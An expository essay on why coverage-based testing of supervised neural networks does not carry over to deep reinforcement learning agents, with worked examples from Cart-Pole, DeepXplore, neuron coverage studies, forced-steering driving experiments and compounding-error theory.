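# Why deep learning testing methods do not carry over to deep reinforcement learning

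## Policies, episodes and the vocabulary of testing

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The network acts, each action earns a numerical reward, and training adjusts the network to collect more reward. Engineers use it to train programs that play games, control robots and drive simulated cars. Before anyone relies on such a program, testers run it in chosen situations to find the ones where it goes wrong. Researchers already had methods for testing neural networks when they took up this problem. Most of these methods were built for image classifiers, and their main ideas came from ordinary software testing.

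An image classifier labels each picture independently, so neither the order of the pictures nor a mistake on one affects the other labels. A driving agent receives a camera frame and returns a steering command, which turns the car and so changes the next frame. If the command is slightly off, the car ends up closer to the kerb, and the agent has to respond to a view that its own action produced. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) uses software engineers' terms for this difference. It calls most neural networks stateless and systems trained by reinforcement learning stateful, meaning that what happens now depends on what happened before.

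### The loop between agent and environment

The usual mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of environment states, a set of agent actions, transition probabilities and a reward function. The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state for every state and action. The reward function assigns a number to each step. Zolfagharian and colleagues give the example of a car on a highway. The agent sees the road through a front camera, and at each time step it can turn left, turn right, go straight or do nothing. It earns a positive reward for a step at more than 60 miles per hour and a negative one for a slower step. The drive ends when ten seconds have passed or the car hits something.

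"Markov" refers to the assumption that, given the present state, earlier states make no difference to what comes next (stated formally in *MDPFuzz*, Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021). A state must therefore include everything about the past that still matters. A car's position alone is not enough, because a parked car and a speeding one at the same spot will soon be in different places. Transitions between states can still be random. In the driving simulator CARLA, other vehicles pick a direction at random when they enter an intersection, and Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, knew of no way to control that choice.

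An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action, and in deep reinforcement learning that rule is a neural network. A deterministic policy always gives the same action for the same observation, while a stochastic one draws the action from a set of probabilities. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introduction to the field, notes that a stochastic policy with a fixed set of actions is built like a classifier, with layers of neurons that process an observation and output a probability for each action instead of each label. This similarity is a large part of why it seems natural to test a policy as one tests a classifier.

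An episode is one complete run of the agent. *DreamTest* (2026), a paper on finding agents' failures, defines an episode as ending when the agent completes the task, a failure occurs or time runs out. A trajectory is the record of the run, written as a sequence of states and actions (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …). OpenAI notes that many writers use the two words interchangeably, but testers have a reason to separate them, because running a new episode takes simulator time while examining a stored trajectory again takes almost none.

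The return is the sum of the rewards collected in an episode. For a trajectory τ with reward $r_t$ at step $t$ and a last step $T$,

$$R(\tau) = r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_T = \sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t .$$

Some training methods use a variant of the return that shrinks each reward by a fixed factor for every step of delay. Either way, the aim of training is a high expected return, which is an average over all the episodes that chance might produce. A policy can have an excellent average return and still fail badly from a few starting points. A tester looks for those starting points.

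A Q-value is the expected return if the agent takes a particular action in a particular state and then follows its policy. In deep Q-learning, a common training method, the network estimates a Q-value for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

### One episode of Cart-Pole

Much of the research on testing agents uses small, fast tasks, and Cart-Pole is one of the most familiar. A pole is attached to a cart by a hinge with no motor, and the agent has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right along a track. The rules are in the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, a documentation page for Gymnasium, a library of such tasks. The state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The two actions are a push to the left and a push to the right, always with the same force. Every step earns a reward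 of 1. The episode ends if the pole tips more than 12 degrees from vertical, if the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre of the track, or after 500 steps (200 in an older version).

At the start, all four numbers take random values between −0.05 and 0.05, so the pole is nearly upright and nearly still. The sample start in Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* has the cart slightly right of centre and drifting left, with the pole leaning about 1.3 degrees to the right and tipping further that way. A sensible policy pushes right to bring the cart back under the pole. That push also sets the pole swinging to the left, so the four numbers change, and a step or two later the better action may be to push left. A policy that kept pushing right would soon topple the pole and end the episode with a small return.

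The policy can also fail more slowly. It may balance the pole well but let the cart drift a little further towards one end of the track with each correction, until the cart passes the 2.4 mark, even if no single push looks like a mistake.

Each step earns a reward of 1, so the return equals the number of steps in the episode. Zolfagharian and colleagues trained an agent on the version with a 200-step limit, and its average return was 124.

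Two other tasks come up often. In the Mountain Car task, specified in the Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car*, an underpowered car starts at the bottom of a valley and must build momentum to reach a flag on the right-hand hill. It loses a point for every step, up to a limit of 200 steps. In the driving task that Pang and colleagues run in the CARLA simulator, the policy receives camera frames and sets the car's steering and speed ten times a second. A collision counts as the failure.

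### Faults, failures and tests

The vocabulary of software testing grew up around programs that a person writes line by line, and a few lines are enough to introduce it. Suppose a car must brake when the gap to the vehicle ahead is shorter than the distance it covers in two seconds, or in four seconds if the road is wet. A programmer writes:

```python
def must_brake(gap, speed, wet):
    seconds = 2
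    if wet:
        seconds = 3
    return gap < seconds * speed
```

*Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016) reports that the engineering standard IEEE 610.12 defines a fault as an incorrect step, process or data definition in a program, such as a 3 that should be a 4. A failure is a system's inability to meet its requirements. A fault is in the code whether or not the code is running, while a failure happens during a particular run and can be observed.

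For a program like this one, a test case is a pair, an input together with the output that ought to come back; *Dynamic Code Coverage with Progressive Detail Levels* (2013) defines it that way. The test oracle is the procedure that decides whether the test passed. Here it only has to compare two values. Three test cases, with the gap in metres and the speed in metres per second, show how a fault can hide:

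| Gap | Speed | Road | Function returns | Correct answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | dry | don't brake | don't brake | pass |
| 50 | 20 | wet | brake | brake | pass |
| 70 | 20 | wet | don't brake | brake | fail |

The dry test never reaches the faulty line. The first wet test does, but the function uses a threshold of 60 metres instead of 80, and a gap of 50 is below both, so the answer is still right. Only the last test exposes the fault. *Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics* (Hossain and Dwyer, 2022) sets out four necessary conditions for detecting a fault. The faulty code must run, it must put the program into a wrong internal state, that state must carry through to the output, and an oracle must check the output and judge it incorrect.

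A tester also needs some idea of when to stop. Test adequacy is how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a program. In an early definition from 1975, which *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (2021) quotes, Goodenough and Gerhart said that an adequacy criterion lays down "what properties of a program must be exercised to constitute a 'thorough' test". The most popular measure is code coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, and its simplest form counts statements. The body of `must_brake` has four statements. The dry test runs three of them, giving 75 percent statement coverage, and adding the first wet test brings it to 100 percent. Those two tests also achieve full branch coverage, a stricter measure that requires every decision to go each way at least once, but both pass without revealing the fault.

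Coverage measures only the first of the four conditions. Hossain and Dwyer point out that a set of tests with no oracle can reach 100 percent coverage, and they cite a large study by Inozemtseva and Holmes that found only a weak correlation between coverage and how well tests detect faults. Coverage can at least identify gaps in testing, because a fault in a line that no test runs cannot show up in any test. This argument assumes that the fault has a specific location in the code and that the tester can tell whether a test reached that location.

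Measuring coverage also requires looking inside the program. In white-box testing, a tester reads the code of `must_brake`, notices the branch for wet roads and chooses an input that reaches it. Black-box testing uses only the specification. The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB) describes it as testing a program "without reference to its internal structure". A black-box tester would also try wet and dry roads, but would do so because both are in the requirement.

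White-box testers of a neural network can see its weights and the activity of individual neurons. This lets them measure neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates above a threshold, which is analogous to statement coverage. In black-box testing of a policy, as Mazouni and Gotlieb practise it, the tester sees the exchange between agent and environment but not the internals of either. Zolfagharian and colleagues use an intermediate approach they call data-box testing, in which the tester has the agent's training data but not its network. They consider this situation common for people testing an agent that another company built.

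### Putting a policy in the program's place

*Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) reduces a testing problem to five parts: a system, the set of inputs it can receive, an oracle, the constraints on testing (such as the computing budget) and a measure of how good the chosen tests are. These parts are easy to identify for `must_brake`. They are harder to identify for a Cart-Pole policy, because its input and output can be defined in at least two ways. One could take the four numbers as the input and a single push as the output, which makes the policy much like `must_brake` or an image classifier. Or one could take the starting state as the input and the whole episode as the output, including up to 500 pushes and how the cart and pole moved in response.

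The choice affects every other term. Zolfagharian and colleagues count a Cart-Pole episode as a failure if the cart runs off the end of the track, where it could do damage, and treat a fallen pole as a normal ending. An oracle for that requirement has to check where the cart went, and judging a single push is not enough. The fault is harder still to locate, because a training procedure set the weights and nobody can point to a wrong line of code. Zolfagharian and colleagues also use "fault" both for a problem in the policy and for the failed episode that results. Coverage is uncertain too, because a test that activates a neuron has run part of the network, but it is much less clear that it has reached a place where a fault might be. Which of these notions (wrong output, test case, oracle, fault, coverage) keep their meaning when a policy is being tested?

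## How supervised neural networks are tested

Researchers had already extended these notions from hand-written programs to supervised neural networks, which learn from examples paired with the right answers. Such a network might take a picture of a handwritten digit and output a label, or take a dashboard camera frame and output a steering angle. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers on testing these networks, defines an error as an answer to a particular input that differs from the answer the task calls for. A test case therefore has the same form as it did for `must_brake`. The difficulty is that nobody has written down the right output for every possible picture.

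### Judging an output

The simplest oracle is labelled data. People label a set of pictures, the developers keep some out of training, and the tester compares the network's answers on those pictures with the labels. Labels are expensive, and even experts struggle to supply them for some tasks. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) points out that a security professional has trouble telling whether a file is malicious without running it.

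Marijan and Gotlieb (2022), in *Software Testing for Machine Learning*, describe two ways to do without labels. In differential testing, the tester gives the same input to several systems that should do the same job and treats disagreement as a sign of error. DeepXplore, the tool that Pei and colleagues built, applies this to neural networks. It starts from a seed picture that all the networks put in the same class, c, and alters the picture until one network disagrees with the rest. To find a useful alteration, it picks one network j at random and looks for a picture x that makes this sum large:

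$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

Here $F_k(x)[c]$ is network k's confidence that the picture belongs to class c. The first two terms add up to more when network j's confidence in c is low and the other networks' confidence is high. The last term is the output of a neuron n that no test has activated yet, and the two λ's set the relative importance of the terms. DeepXplore calculates how changing each pixel would change the sum, adjusts the pixels slightly to increase it, and repeats. Training uses the same calculus to adjust the network's weights instead of the picture.

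Pei and colleagues used DeepXplore to test three networks on each of five datasets. With 2,000 seeds per network, it found between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements for each of the three steering networks. In their best-known example, a steering network outputs a left turn for a picture of a bend and a right turn for a slightly darker copy. The test used still frames from footage of human drivers, and no car was moving. Pei and colleagues describe the second case as a car crashing into the guardrail, based on one steering output for one frame.

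Disagreement between networks does not show which one is wrong, so Pei and colleagues treat the majority's answer as correct. If all the networks make the same mistake, the test does not detect it. Networks can also be too similar for the comparison to work. DeepXplore could not find an input on which two digit classifiers disagreed when their training sets differed by a single image.

Metamorphic testing needs only one network. The tester changes an input in a way whose effect on the right answer is known, then compares the network's outputs before and after. If a transformation $m$ should make no difference, the requirement is

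$$f(m(x)) = f(x),$$

with some tolerance when the output is a number such as a steering angle. A bend in the road is the same bend in the rain, so the angle should hardly change. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, describe a tool called DeepRoad that uses a second, picture-generating network to add rain or snow to road scenes. Another tool, DeepTest, changes properties such as contrast, scale and blur, though Marijan and Gotlieb report that its pictures were not realistic enough for testing real-world systems. They add that writing suitable transformations takes a lot of work when the range of inputs is large. And a network that gives the same wrong angle in sunshine and in rain satisfies the requirement.

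A tester can compare a network's output with a label, with other networks' outputs, or with the same network's output on an altered picture. In each case, the tester knows the result as soon as the networks have produced their outputs, and later events don't affect it.

### Neuron coverage

Code coverage is almost useless for deciding when to stop testing a network, because the program that runs the network performs the same operations for every picture. Pei and colleagues gave each of their 15 networks ten random inputs, and every line of the Python code ran. They therefore proposed counting neurons instead. For a set of tests T, a set of neurons N and a threshold t,

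$$\mathrm{NC}(T,t) = \frac{|\{\,n \in N : \text{out}(n,x) > t \text{ for at least one } x \in T\,\}|}{|N|}.$$

With a threshold of 0.75, the ten inputs never covered more than 34 percent of a network's neurons.

A small network makes the calculation concrete. Suppose a picture has just two pixels, with brightnesses a and b between 0 and 1, and the network should report "uneven" if they differ by more than 0.5. It has four neurons:

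$$h_1 = \max(0,\, a-b), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, b-a),$$
$$h_3 = \max(0,\, a+b-1), \qquad o = \max(0,\, h_1+h_2-h_3).$$

It reports "uneven" when o is above 0.5. Three test pictures give these values:

| Picture (a, b) | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | o | Answer | Coverage so far (t = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.1) | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | uneven | 2/4 |
| (0.1, 0.7) | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | uneven | 3/4 |
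| (0.9, 0.8) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | even | 4/4 |

All three answers are right and coverage is 100 percent. The network still gets the picture (1.0, 0.4) wrong. The pixels differ by 0.6, but h₁ is 0.6, h₃ is 0.4 and o is only 0.2, so the network outputs "even". This picture activates h₁, h₃ and o, which the earlier tests had already activated. A tester who stopped at full coverage would have missed the fault, and the tester of `must_brake` could miss one in the same way.

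Pei and colleagues printed the formula with a symbol meaning "for every input" instead of "for at least one input", which would give zero here, since no neuron is active for all three pictures. Their description makes clear that they meant "at least one", and Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) write the formula correctly in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*.

Coverage also depends heavily on the threshold. Raising t to 0.65 lowers the coverage of the same three pictures to 75 percent, and at 0.75 it is zero. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured a similar drop in eight real networks, where the average coverage of unaltered pictures fell from 85.6 percent at a threshold of 0 to 1.2 percent at 0.75. The definition does not specify which threshold corresponds to thorough testing.

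### Finer criteria and surprise

Neuron coverage treats a neuron as either on or off. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, replaced this with criteria that use the size of the output. They run the training data through the network and record each neuron's lowest and highest output, $\text{low}_n$ and $\text{high}_n$. They then cut the range between the two into k equal sections, $S_1^n$ to $S_k^n$, and count how many sections the tests reach:

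$$\mathrm{KMNC}(T,k) = \frac{\sum_{n \in N} |\{\,S_i^n : \text{out}(n,x) \in S_i^n \text{ for at least one } x \in T\,\}|}{k \times |N|}.$$

This is k-multisection neuron coverage. In the two-pixel network, suppose training produced values of h₁ from 0 to 0.8 and k is 4. The three tests gave 0.7, which falls in the top section, and 0 and 0.1, which both fall in the bottom one, so they cover two of the four sections.

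Ma and colleagues call outputs outside the recorded range corner cases. Neuron boundary coverage counts how many neurons the tests push above their highest recorded output (the set U) or below their lowest (the set L):

$$\mathrm{NBC}(T) = \frac{|U| + |L|}{2\,|N|}.$$

The picture (1.0, 0.1) would do this for h₁ because it produces a value of 0.9. But h₁ can never go below zero, so no picture can reach its lower corner, and a network of such neurons could never score above 50 percent. Researchers have since proposed many more criteria. *Themis* (2024), a paper on a testing tool, lists some based on combinations of neurons within a layer and others based on chains of linked neurons across layers.

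Surprise adequacy, which Kim and colleagues introduced, looks at all the chosen neurons together. It compares the list of neuron outputs that a new input produces, its activation trace, with the traces of the training data. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, give formulas for two versions. The likelihood-based version estimates how densely the training traces cluster around the new trace, calls this density $\hat{p}(x)$, and takes

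$$\mathrm{LSA}(x) = -\log \hat{p}(x),$$

so an input in a sparse region gets a high score. The distance-based version divides the distance to the nearest training trace in the class that the network predicted by the distance to the nearest one in any other class:

$$\mathrm{DSA}(x) = \frac{d_{\text{same}}}{d_{\text{other}}}.$$

If a picture that the network labels "7" lies 4 units from the nearest training 7 and 2 units from the nearest training 1, its score is 2, and the label looks doubtful. To turn the scores into a coverage measure, the tester divides their range into intervals and counts how many contain at least one test's score. The idea is that a good test input should be surprising compared with the training data without being irrelevant to the network's task.

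### What the methods take for granted

These oracles and criteria differ a good deal, but they rest on the same four assumptions.

- Inputs are separate. A set of tests has no order in any of the formulas above, and shuffling the pictures changes neither the verdicts nor the coverage.
- An output can be judged alone. A wrong label is an error whatever the network does with the next picture, and the guardrail example treats a steering angle in the same way.
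- Inputs can be altered freely. DeepXplore may darken a picture or put a black rectangle anywhere in it, as long as a camera could have produced the result. The tester need not explain how the car came to be in front of that scene.
- The network is the whole system. The tester runs the network by itself, and coverage counts its neurons and nothing else.

All four are reasonable for a program that sorts photographs. They are already doubtful for the steering networks, whose outputs are meant to move a car but never do so in the tests.

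### Does higher coverage find more faults?

All the coverage criteria also depend on the assumption that tests with higher coverage are better. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) noted in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* that it was still unknown whether this was true.

Pei and colleagues had offered some evidence for it. In a network of 268 neurons, two pictures of the same digit shared about 74 active neurons, while two pictures of different digits shared only about 46, so activity does reflect something about the content. They also ran DeepXplore on handwritten digits with and without the coverage term. With it, the altered pictures were more diverse in all three runs, although DeepXplore found fewer disagreements (776 instead of 871 in one run). However, they measured diversity by how much the pixels differed from the seed picture, and heavier alteration would raise that number too. An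 adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that the network gets it wrong. Ma and colleagues found that adding adversarial examples to a test set raised its coverage, but it doesn't follow that raising coverage leads to more wrong answers.

Within two years of the first coverage criteria, researchers had begun to doubt them. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) reported that adversarial examples are spread throughout the space that the criteria divide, so a tester does not have to reach any particular region to find them.

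Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether coverage is related to robustness in 100 image classifiers. They trained 25, attacked each with three methods for making adversarial examples, and retrained each one separately on the results of each attack, which produced the other 75. One of their measures of robustness, meaning resistance to such attacks, was the CLEVER score, which estimates how much a picture must change before the network's answer can change. The correlation between neuron coverage and this score was slightly negative, between −0.16 and −0.29 on a scale from −1 to 1. Retraining that raised neuron coverage did not tend to raise robustness. The results varied between network designs, and one family often showed the opposite correlations to the others.

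Yan and colleagues more closely followed the routine of ordinary software testing, in which testers add tests, find faults and fix them. They built eleven training sets for each of eight image classifiers. The first was the original set, and each later set added 250 pictures that raised coverage to the one before it. They retrained the classifier on each set. None of the eleven quality measures rose or fell steadily as coverage increased.

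Yan and colleagues also compared two ways of producing failures. DeepHunter, a coverage-guided tool, applies changes such as rotation, blur and brightness. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does not use coverage and changes pixels in whatever direction most increases the network's error. PGD succeeded at least 99.8 percent of the time on seven of the eight networks, while DeepHunter's success rate ranged from 62 to 94 percent. When they restricted PGD so that coverage barely changed, it still succeeded almost every time. This is probably the strongest evidence against using coverage to decide when to stop testing, because it means that many failures involve neurons that the tests have already covered.

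Harel-Canada and colleagues tried to raise neuron coverage by modifying two standard attacks to reward spreading activity over more neurons. They generated 2,095 test suites of 100 pictures each and measured whether suites with higher coverage caused more wrong answers. Of the 64 correlations, one for each combination of eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds, only 2 were both positive and strong, and 33 were negative. The design may account for part of this, since a search that has to spread activity has less freedom to cause errors, and the attacks' average success rate fell from 65 to 35 percent as the weight on this reward grew. Higher coverage also tended to make the pictures look less natural; coverage and naturalness were negatively correlated in 44 of 64 cases. Harel-Canada and colleagues report a lack of correlation and do not claim that neuron coverage is useless, but their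 results do count against using it as the goal of a search.

Yang and colleagues repeated Yan and colleagues' work with a fourth dataset, a larger network and more attacks, on nine models in all. In a more direct test, they took altered pictures that a network got wrong and separated those that raised coverage from those that did not. Both groups contained only failures from the same kinds of alteration, so they differed mainly in coverage. If coverage matters, retraining on the pictures that raised it should produce better networks than retraining on the others. On eleven quality measures, the differences between the retrained networks had p-values from 0.079 to 0.487, all above the usual limit of 0.05. These results give no reason to expect a benefit from raising coverage, though they don't rule out a small one.

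The replication also confirmed that attacks like PGD find more failures than coverage-guided tools (p < 0.001). However, the coverage-guided tool DeepHunter found failures that retraining on PGD-style examples did not repair, even when DeepHunter could use only the simple pixel changes available to PGD. The experiment does not show that DeepHunter found these failures because of coverage.

Yan and colleagues suggest why the analogy between neural networks and code fails. A test that reaches a new statement in a program runs some new functionality. A neuron's output, however, varies continuously, and what the network computes may depend on the whole pattern of outputs, so a single neuron crossing a threshold may have no special meaning. Repair also differs, because a programmer fixes a bug by changing a few lines, while Dong and colleagues point out that retraining can produce what is in effect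 a new network. Even for ordinary programs, the link between code coverage and software quality is disputed. Yan and colleagues treat it as well established, while Harel-Canada and colleagues cite the study by Inozemtseva and Holmes as a reason to doubt it.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small image classifiers, and most of the studies measure quality by resistance to deliberate attack, which is only one of the qualities a tester might care about. Yan and colleagues left open whether someone may find a criterion that tracks robustness. Five years later, Guo and colleagues still listed the relation between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem. Anyone who measures neuron coverage on a reinforcement learning agent faces this problem in addition to the difficulties that come from acting over many steps.

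## Why a wrong output is not a failed episode

The simplest way to carry supervised testing over to an agent is to collect observations, run the policy on each one and count the actions that look wrong. The argument against doing this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Tests of supervised networks judge outputs one at a time.
2. The requirement on an agent concerns the episode, for example that the car reaches the end of the road without hitting anything.
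3. A wrong output is neither sufficient nor necessary for a failed episode.
4. Therefore, the number of wrong outputs does not measure how often the agent fails.

In *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023) found that most work on verifying neural networks considers single calls to the network, as in image classification, and ignores sequences of decisions. Most requirements on agents, however, concern the outcome of a series of actions. Some do apply to single actions. If a robot arm must never apply more than a certain force, one excessive command breaks the requirement whatever happens next, so a tester can judge that command alone.

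An action is "wrong" here if it fails one of the comparisons that testers use for supervised networks, such as a comparison with what a human driver did. A wrong action is neither necessary nor sufficient for a failed episode, but wrong actions might still accompany failures often enough to predict them. Only experiments can settle whether they do.

### Wrong actions without a failure

Pang and colleagues tested whether wrong actions lead to failures, using a driving agent that had won the camera-only track of a competition in the CARLA simulator. In a trial run, the agent's steering value was 0.02, almost straight ahead, and they forced it to 0.5, a clear right turn. A tester who checks outputs for consistency would call this an error. Over the next few frames, the agent steered back and the car drove on normally.

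They then ran 1,000 drives from random starting configurations, each lasting ten seconds, or 100 frames. In randomly chosen frames they replaced the agent's steering with hard left or hard right, which are rare in normal driving, and recorded how often the car collided.

| Frames with forced steering | Drives that ended in a collision |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 2.3% |
| 25% | 6.0% |
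| 50% | 11.5% |

Even when half of the steering commands were extreme and wrong, almost nine in ten drives ended without a collision. Pang and colleagues conclude that an oracle for agents should check for dangerous states, such as collisions, instead of inconsistent outputs.

They contrast this with the results of MDPFuzz, their tool for finding starting configurations that lead to failures. MDPFuzz changed only the vehicles' initial positions and angles and left the agent to steer. In 12 hours it found about 162 collisions, averaged over three runs, from about 3,477 altered starts, a rate of 4.7 percent. That is higher than the collision rate with a tenth of the agent's steering commands overridden. The two rates are not directly comparable, because MDPFuzz searches for bad starts, while Pang and colleagues chose which frames to override at random. In two hours of random sampling before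 the search, only one start led to a collision.

The forced-steering experiment gives good evidence that this agent usually recovers from one frame of extreme steering. A frame lasts a tenth of a second, during which a car at 36 kilometres per hour travels one metre. The experiment does not show that an agent's own errors are equally harmless.

One reason is that Pang and colleagues scattered the errors at random. If the direction also varied from frame to frame, most of the errors cancelled out, because 50 pushes in random directions typically leave only about seven more on one side than on the other. Codevilla, López and colleagues point out in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) that uncorrelated errors may only make a car weave slightly around its path, while a lasting bias to one side inevitably ends in a crash. A policy's own errors are more likely to be lasting,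 because successive camera frames look much alike and a network that misreads a bend in one frame will probably misread it in the next.

The drives also lasted only ten seconds. If the car started from rest, as it does in MDPFuzz's CARLA tests, it spent part of that time moving too slowly for bad steering to matter much. Only collisions counted as failures, so a drive that ended on the wrong side of the road would have passed.

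A much more recent experiment shows how much the effect of an error depends on its place and direction. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested driving models on turns at junctions, using simulators that reconstruct scenes from recordings of real drives. They chose turns that a model normally completed and rotated the car by four degrees as it entered the junction. Rotating it towards the inside of the turn made one model fail 3 of 17 turns and another fail 5 of 27. Rotating it towards the outside made a third model fail 14 of 44. For each model, rotating the car in the opposite direction caused no failures. Moving the car sideways by five centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs.

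A policy can easily produce an error of this size, because a wrong plan that lasts half a second inside a junction turns the car by three to six degrees. Most of the models would steer back on a straight road. A tester can therefore infer little about an error's consequences from its size without also knowing where the car is and which way the error pushes it.

Some outputs that look wrong are not mistakes. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a 2026 survey, notes that comparisons with a recorded driver often penalise valid alternatives. For example, a car can move out early or late to pass a parked van. If the human moved out late, a policy that moves out early gets a bad score on every frame until the human moves out too.

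### Failures without a clearly wrong action

An episode can also fail even though every action looks acceptable. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) describes an example from tests of steering networks trained on footage of real roads. In one simulated scenario, the network's steering angle was within one degree of the correct angle on every image. When the same network steered the car through that scenario, the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane, which counted as leaving the lane.

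A rough calculation shows how this can happen. A car that travels one degree off the direction of the road drifts 1.5 metres sideways after

$$\frac{1.5}{\sin 1^\circ} \approx 86 \text{ metres},$$

which takes about ten seconds at 30 kilometres per hour. If the error keeps turning the wheels, so that the car follows a curve, the car gets there sooner. The errors do not have to grow. They only have to keep pointing the same way without anything correcting them.

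One could object that some action must have been wrong, since a better policy would have kept the car in its lane. This is true in a strict sense. If the agent had taken exactly the same actions as a successful policy from the same start, the two drives would have been identical, apart from chance events. Every avoidable failure therefore contains some difference from what a successful policy would have done. But the difference may be too small for a tester to treat as an error. In the road footage that Ul Haq and colleagues used, the human driver's own steering fluctuated by up to about three degrees on straight roads. A tolerance strict enough to catch a one-degree error would also condemn much of the human's driving. (Judging each action by its effect on the expected return avoids fixed tolerances, but it brings problems of its own.)

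Small errors can also build up as delay rather than as distance off course. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a car that drives slightly too slowly. Over four seconds, this lowers its progress score by about 2 percent. Over a whole route, the car misses a green light, waits through the red one, falls behind schedule and runs out of time. They call this a snowball effect and offer it as a possible but untested explanation for their results. The drifting cart in Cart-Pole fails in a similar way.

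### Errors that change the next input

An agent's errors also affect what it observes next, and it may be worse at handling the new observations. Theorists have studied this mainly in behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. An expert performs the task, and a network learns by ordinary supervised training to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. The training data contain only states that the expert reached, so a mistake may take the network into states where it has had no training and is likely to make further mistakes, a problem called compounding error.

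Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 how bad it can get, and Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, restate their result. Suppose an episode has H steps, each worth one point, and the network errs with probability ε at each step while it is in the expert's states. If errors had no effect on later inputs and each one cost a point, the expected loss would be εH. But in the worst case, an error at step t sends the agent somewhere it cannot recover from, and it loses that point and all the later ones, H − t + 1 in total. Adding up the possible losses gives

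$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon\,(H-t+1) \;=\; \varepsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2},$$

which grows with the square of the episode's length. With 300 steps and an error rate of 0.1 percent, the expected loss is 0.3 points if errors have no further effect, and up to 45 points if each one ruins the rest of the episode. The per-step error rate is the same in both cases. Ross and Bagnell also showed that this quadratic growth can really occur, even in an environment with only three states.

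Foster and colleagues describe a recoverability parameter, μ, which is the most that a single wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If μ is small, as it is for a car on a wide, empty road, the loss grows only in proportion to the length of the episode. This holds only if the learner trains in states that it reaches itself, with the expert supplying the right action for each one.

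Theorists disagree somewhat about how far training can avoid the quadratic growth. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no learning method can avoid it without further assumptions. Foster and colleagues add the assumption that one network with the same weights chooses the action at every step. They prove that, with a deterministic expert and a suitable training loss, the number of demonstrations behaviour cloning needs then grows only linearly with episode length. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the loss relative to the maximum did not grow in longer episodes. However, their proof limits the chance that the network departs from the expert anywhere in a trajectory. A tester who knows only the per-step error rate, measured in the expert's states, still faces the quadratic worst case.

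Reinforcement learning largely avoids this mismatch in training because the agent learns from states it reaches through its own actions. It has practiced recovering from its mistakes, which may be why the agent in the forced-steering experiment coped so well. But testing the finished policy on recorded human drives brings the mismatch back, because the recordings leave out the states the policy would reach after its own mistakes.

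Gao and colleagues measured this effect for one driving model at junctions by counting how often its plan for two seconds ahead strayed more than one metre from the human's path. This happened in 2 to 3 percent of frames when the model planned from positions on the recorded drive, and in 12 percent when it drove on from its own positions. They also trained a lane-keeping model to make turns, partly on states it had reached through its own driving. Without those states in the training data, the share of turns it completed was 9 to 15 percentage points lower on each of three benchmarks.

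### From errors per step to failures per episode

A short calculation shows why the ability to recover matters so much. Suppose an agent makes an error with probability p at each step and recovers from a fraction r of its errors, independently each time. It fails if there is at least one error from which it does not recover. Over H steps, the probability of failure is

$$P(\text{failure}) = 1 - \bigl(1 - p(1-r)\bigr)^{H}.$$

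For an error rate of 0.1 percent and an episode of 300 steps, this gives:

| Errors from which the agent recovers | Episodes that fail |
|---|---|
| none | 26% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 90% | 3.0% |
| 99% | 0.3% |

All four agents choose the right action 99.9 percent of the time, so a test that judges each output separately would give them the same score, even though one fails almost ninety times as often as another. To tell them apart, a tester has to let each agent make an error and watch what happens afterwards.

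The forced-steering results fit this formula surprisingly well. Each drive had 100 frames, so we can calculate the number of forced errors in each row of the table and solve for the chance that a single forced frame causes a collision. The rows from 5 to 50 percent give 0.30, 0.23, 0.25 and 0.24 percent, or about one collision for every 400 forced frames. The first row had no collisions, but that could be chance. At the same rate, 1,000 drives with one forced frame each would produce about two or three collisions on average, with an 8 percent chance of none. The results therefore suggest that each error carries a small risk, and they give no reason to think that single errors are completely safe.

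The fit is good because Pang and colleagues chose the frames at random, so the errors were close to independent. An agent's own errors depend on one another, which can distort the calculation in several ways.

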